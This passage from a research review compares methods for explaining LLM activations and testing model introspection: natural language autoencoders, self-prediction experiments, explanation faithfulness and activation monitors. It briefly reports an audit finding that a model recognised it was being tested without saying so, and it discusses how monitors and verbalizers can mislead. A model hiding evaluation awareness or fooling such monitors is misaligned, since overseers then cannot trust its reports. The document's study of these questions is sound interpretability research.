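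Sharing nearly all its weights with the target therefore does not enable an oracle to reliably distinguish its correct descriptions of the target from its incorrect ones. These experiments do not show whether an unrelated model would have done worse, because all four oracles were built on the same base model as their targets.

### Natural language autoencoders

Activation oracles learn from questions whose answers the researcher already has. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), a team led from Anthropic, removed the need for such answers. A natural language autoencoder works like a sparse autoencoder but uses a written description in place of a list of features. One language model, the verbalizer V, describes an activation h in words. Another, the reconstructor R, tries to rebuild the activation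 from the description alone. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, explains that both start as copies of the target, and that reinforcement learning trains them together to minimise the reconstruction error:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(h)}\big[\lVert h-R(z)\rVert_2^2\big].$$

Nothing in this formula rewards a true description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still found the descriptions readable and, by their own evaluations, more informative as training went on. In three of Anthropic's Claude models, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Munigety reports that the descriptions also helped in a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 by revealing that the model had recognised a test without mentioning it.

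Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that successful reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation, not that it describes it correctly. An extreme case makes the point. Suppose the verbalizer writes "medicine" for every activation about law and "law" for every activation about medicine. If the reconstructor has learned the same swap, it will rebuild every activation perfectly from a false description. More generally, if π is any rule that exchanges one text for another without merging any two,

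$$R\big(\pi^{-1}(\pi(V(h)))\big)=R(V(h)),$$

so a verbalizer that applies the rule and a reconstructor that reverses it get exactly the same reconstruction error as the honest pair.

Such a complete swap is unlikely in practice, probably because both halves start as copies of a model that already uses "law" to mean law. The shared starting point may therefore preserve the usual meanings of words, which the training objective does not do. But a shared starting point doesn't stop the verbalizer from adding false details. Munigety reports that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found demonstrably false claims about the target's input, and that these did not become rarer with training.

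Results on other models are less favourable still. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeats the method on three open models and finds that invented claims became more common as reconstruction improved. This may be because a wrong detail can still help reconstruction. If the target was processing a Danish court case, "a Swedish court case" may produce a reconstruction closer to the activation than "a legal text" would, although only the vaguer description is true. This would fit Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' finding that claims about the general theme are right more often than specific ones. They also found that a claim is more reliable if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

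The same paper proposes a variant called Flow-NLA, which kept most of the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth in invented claims. The paper measures usefulness by having a separate language model make predictions from the correct description and from a description of something else, then comparing the results. Because that model had no part in the training, it could not have learned a private code. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) similarly distinguishes reconstruction by the model trained alongside the verbalizer from reconstruction by an independent model.

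A description can pass these checks and still fail to explain the target's behaviour. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* checks whether each claim is true of the activation, and explicitly does not check whether it describes what the target computes next. An activation may encode that a text is about law even if nothing later in the network uses that information. Testing whether the target uses it requires intervening on the target, as in circuit tracing.

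## Language models predicting their own behaviour and another model's

The translation objection doesn't apply when an explainer must predict the target's behaviour from text alone, without receiving any activations. If the target still predicts its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same kind of examples does, its advantage must come from something other than translation.

### The self-trained and cross-trained models

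Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, devised what has become the usual test:

1. They run the target on many short prompts, such as a number sequence to continue, and record a property of each output, such as whether the number is even.
2. They fine-tune the target to predict that property. Each question presents the prompt as a hypothetical and asks, for instance, whether the output would have been even or odd. The result is the self-trained model.
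3. They fine-tune a different model on the same number and mix of questions about the target. The result is the cross-trained model.
4. They test both models on kinds of prompt that neither saw in training.

The questions ask for a property of the output because a model asked for its whole output could ignore the word "suppose" and answer the prompt. Neither model may write out any reasoning before answering. Fine-tuning slightly changes the target, so the cross-trained model learns from the behaviour of the self-trained version, which both models have to predict. If anything, this favours the cross-trained model.

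Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained to predict Llama's behaviour, did so 31.8% of the time. With the roles swapped, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o, so the gap can't be due to one model being better at prediction in general. More training data would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, the weakest model tested, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

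The self-trained models' predictions also reflected how likely the target's alternative outputs were, even though the training examples recorded only its most likely output. If a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second letter of its answer is "a". On a task of this kind, self-training reduced Llama's average error in these probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, while cross-training reduced it only to 21.3.

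In another experiment, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned the self-trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-4o's behaviour changed on other prompts too. The fine-tuning included no new questions about GPT-4o itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict its own behaviour works out internally what it would answer and then computes the requested property of that answer. Asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might arrive at "Fuji" in its middle layers and then extract the "u". They did not look inside the models to check this.

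If a model predicts its own behaviour by answering the prompt and then extracting the relevant property from its answer, it is acting as its own surrogate. Suppose a predictor always does this and extracts the property correctly half the time. A copy of the target would be right 50% of the time. Another model that would give the same output as the target on 60% of prompts would be right only 30% of the time, plus some lucky guesses. The advantage of self-prediction would then depend on how often the two models behave differently, and Binder and colleagues deliberately chose models that do. A model could also predict itself this way without any information about why it gives the output.

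The advantage disappeared on tasks with long outputs. Self-trained models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting, for example, the main character of a story or the sentiment of a film review they would write. Self-simulation explains this well, because a model can't compose a whole story internally before producing its first word.

The self-trained models also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would influence their answers. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Self-trained models showed no consistent improvement on most other tests of self-knowledge either.

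### What counts as introspection

Whether a model that simulates itself is introspecting depends on the definition of introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comşa and Shanahan (2025) propose a "lightweight" definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. In their example, a model writes a sentence about elephants and then judges from the sentence whether its sampling temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, is high or low.

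Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this lightweight definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. If the person reads it and correctly says they have a fever, their report meets the definition, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues' narrower definition requires introspection to give information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process that uses no more computation and is available to a third party without special knowledge. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, finds this narrower definition more compelling, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) bases a criterion of "strict privileged access" on it.

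Song and colleagues repeated the temperature experiment with two GPT-4 models and two Gemini models. They varied the temperature and asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or a sentence of no specified kind. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. When each model judged sentences written by the others, it did no worse than the model that had written them. But none did better than chance, so the experiment shows only that these models could not report their temperature without training. This is compatible with Binder and colleagues' results, because their models also predicted themselves poorly before training.

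The narrower definition also creates a difficulty for Binder and colleagues' positive results. A third party could run the target on the prompt and read the second letter of its output, which takes about as much computation as asking the hypothetical question and is far more reliable. Read strictly, the definition therefore excludes self-prediction whenever outsiders can run the target. Song and colleagues nevertheless cite these results as evidence of privileged access. The comparison between self-trained and cross-trained models is informative only if the outsider has to use another model, for example because the owner keeps the target secret.

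### Re-tests with simpler explanations

Singh and colleagues accept that a model that simulates itself would have privileged access, but deny that this would be introspection in their stronger sense, because the model need not represent its own states as such. They re-tested Ji-An and colleagues' experiment and two other claims that models can report their internal states, but did not rerun Binder and colleagues' experiment.

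Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tested whether models could predict how strongly they held conflicting beliefs. For example, a model may have learned that Paris is the capital of France, while its prompt contains evidence for Rome. The researchers calculated the strength of each belief from the model's activations, sorted the results into three groups and asked the model to predict the group. Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B were right between 42% and 54% of the time. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the initial vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", without the prompt. The classifiers were right between 48% and 57% of the time and at least matched the models in every comparison. The models could therefore have done the task using information about the names, such as how common they are.

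Singh and colleagues also re-tested Lindsey's finding that Claude models can sometimes detect when a researcher adds a vector for a concept to their activations. Claude's activations are not public, so they used open models and added a condition in which the prompt only told the model that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported that someone had altered their activations in this condition too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models still could not tell the two cases apart.

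The models may therefore have noticed only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues cite a related argument from *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) that models detect an anomaly but cannot identify the concept. Neither argument rules out self-monitoring, since a system could monitor its own states without knowing what had changed them.

### Explanations that help others predict the model

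A model's account of its decision might contain useful information even if it can't report its activations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether such accounts help other models to predict it. A model reads a short description of a patient, for example, and says whether the patient has heart disease and why. A second model, the predictor, sees this answer and a description of another patient who differs in one or two features. It predicts what the first model will say about the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If A is the predictor's accuracy, the normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is

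$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}.$$

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, NSG is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. A score of 100% would mean that the explanation allows perfect prediction, and a negative score would mean that it misleads the predictor.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped, with NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. Using the top three models in each family, they then replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer.

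| Family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, another family's explanation | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |

The models' own explanations were consistently better, but explanations from other model families provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. The difference is smaller when measured in accuracy, because NSG is a share of the predictor's errors rather than of all its predictions. Judging by the published ranges, the predictors were already right about two-thirds of the time or slightly more without an explanation, so the advantage was roughly 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points of accuracy.

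Mayne and colleagues see this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, but their comparison is less strict than Binder and colleagues'. The other model was explaining its own answer and had not been trained on the target's decisions. Two banks might refuse the same applicant, one because of her income and the other because of her debts. The second bank's explanation would then be a poor guide to the first bank's other decisions, even if the first bank had no special insight into itself. To measure such insight, we would have to let the second bank study the first one's past decisions before it writes its explanation.

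Among the models for which Mayne and colleagues list figures, 5.8% to 15.1% of the models' own explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the men and women swapped places.

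### Cross-trained models that do as well

The strictest recent comparison found no advantage for self-prediction. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied unexpected behaviour on realistic prompts. A second language model, the investigator, edited each prompt and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a function in a piece of code and gave the wrong range for its results in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameter names, "max" and "min", apparently caused the error, which occurred in 1 of 30 responses after the investigator renamed them "a" and "b".

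Each investigation produces claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues count a claim as true if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was 15 points or less. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge such claims about themselves and about each other, using 23,944 examples each time. On more than 1,300 new claims about each model, the model trained to judge claims about itself did no better than the other model trained to judge claims about it.

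All four trained models matched or came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on either target and saw only the transcript. This makes the result harder to interpret, because the task may require little knowledge specific to the target. The selection of claims may have further reduced the need for such knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues filtered out cases in which small changes of wording altered the output for no clear reason, such as a character's name changing from Sarah to Anna. A copy of the target might have an advantage in these cases because it shares the target's quirks. They report that removing the filters did not change their main conclusions.

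In a separate experiment, Opus had access to tools that read Gemma's activations: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder. None of them improved its judgements about Gemma. The chance that Opus rated a random true claim above a random false one, a measure called AUROC, was 0.814 without tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly gave the feature as the cause for only 0.6% of true claims. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a channel the user had not mentioned, because it had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, which led Opus to wrongly conclude that changing the default would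 make no difference.

### Activations from the original run

Even if another model can predict the target from text, the activations that produced an answer might contain extra information. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested this without a second model in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* They attached a small LoRA adapter, the monitor, to the target and activated it only after the target had answered. The monitor reads the stored results of the earlier computation and predicts whether the answer would have been different without a hint in the prompt.

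They trained other monitors on a later pass by the same model over altered versions of the conversation. One version paraphrased the user's text, another kept the words but put the whole conversation in a single message, and a third added a system prompt saying that the conversation was a replay. All the monitors had to predict what happened in the original run. The table gives their AUROC on moral questions from an online forum, where the hint was the user's own opinion.

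| What the monitor reads | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversation | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Replay with a system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Replay in a single message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased conversation | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Only the margin between the two answers | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

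Reading the original computation helped every time, but it beat the best alternative by at most 0.014. The only information the last row uses from the original run is how strongly the target preferred the hinted answer to the other one. A narrow preference suggests that the hint determined the answer, and the strength of the preference alone was nearly as informative as the full activations.

The original computation helped more in difficult cases. The margin was a much less reliable guide on questions where paraphrasing changed the target's answer without a hint, with an AUROC as much as 0.275 lower than on other questions. Monitors that read the original computation had the highest average score for all four models, often with a larger lead than before. They also had an advantage in forecasting the effect of a hint that the target had not yet seen.

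All these monitors share the target's weights, so the experiment measures how much the original activations help, not how much being the same model helps. Oldfield and colleagues recreated those activations by replaying the exact text and got almost the same results as with the live ones, which suggests that the activations need not be captured during the original run.

### Why the results differ

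Hidden reasoning traces can't explain why Binder and colleagues found an advantage for self-prediction and Karvonen and colleagues did not, because neither group let the models reason in writing. Such traces may explain part of Mayne and colleagues' result. The advantage was smallest for Gemma 3, the only family without a hidden trace. But Gemma 3 still showed an advantage, and its interval overlaps those of every other family except GPT-5.

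Differences between the paired models don't explain the split either. Karvonen and colleagues note that they used the same pair of models as Li and colleagues, who did find an advantage in their input-ablation test. GPT-4o and Llama 70B likewise produced a large gap on short outputs and none on hints. But none of these experiments tested a documented close relative of the target, such as a later version built from the same weights. If self-simulation is the mechanism, a relative that gives nearly the same answers should predict the target nearly as well as the target predicts itself.

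Without training, the models in Binder and colleagues' experiments barely beat guessing the most common answer. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their varied task may need more data, because both models must learn the target's general habits before any privileged information can help. But Li and colleagues' explainers had their largest advantage over a foreign model when training data was scarce, although part of that advantage came from not having to translate activations. Oldfield and colleagues' monitors also benefited from the original computation early in training. These experiments give no sign of an advantage that appears only after a great deal of training, though one is possible.

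Differences between the tasks most likely explain the mixed results. Binder and colleagues found an advantage when the answer depended on exactly which word or number the target would produce, and Li and colleagues found one when the model had to name the target's new answer. Neither Binder and colleagues' test with hints nor Karvonen and colleagues' experiment showed an advantage, and in both the model had to predict only whether something would change.

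Asking predictors to name the target's answer, rather than just say whether it will change, could favour a copy of the target. Suppose removing a hint changes the target's answer in half of all cases. A copy of the target and another model each predict whether the answer will change, and both are right 80% of the time when it changes and 80% of the time when it doesn't. Both therefore score 80% on the yes/no question. If they must also name the answer, they can read it from the transcript when it stays the same. When they correctly predict a change, the copy names the new answer 90% of the time and the other model 60%. The copy then scores 76% and the other model 64%, although they are equally good at predicting whether the hint mattered.

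This explanation fits the results but remains a guess, because the experiments also differed in their prompts and output lengths. Researchers could test it by asking the same pair of models both kinds of question about the same transcripts. If the copy has an advantage only when it has to name the answer, it can predict what the target would say but has no special information about what influenced the target's answer.
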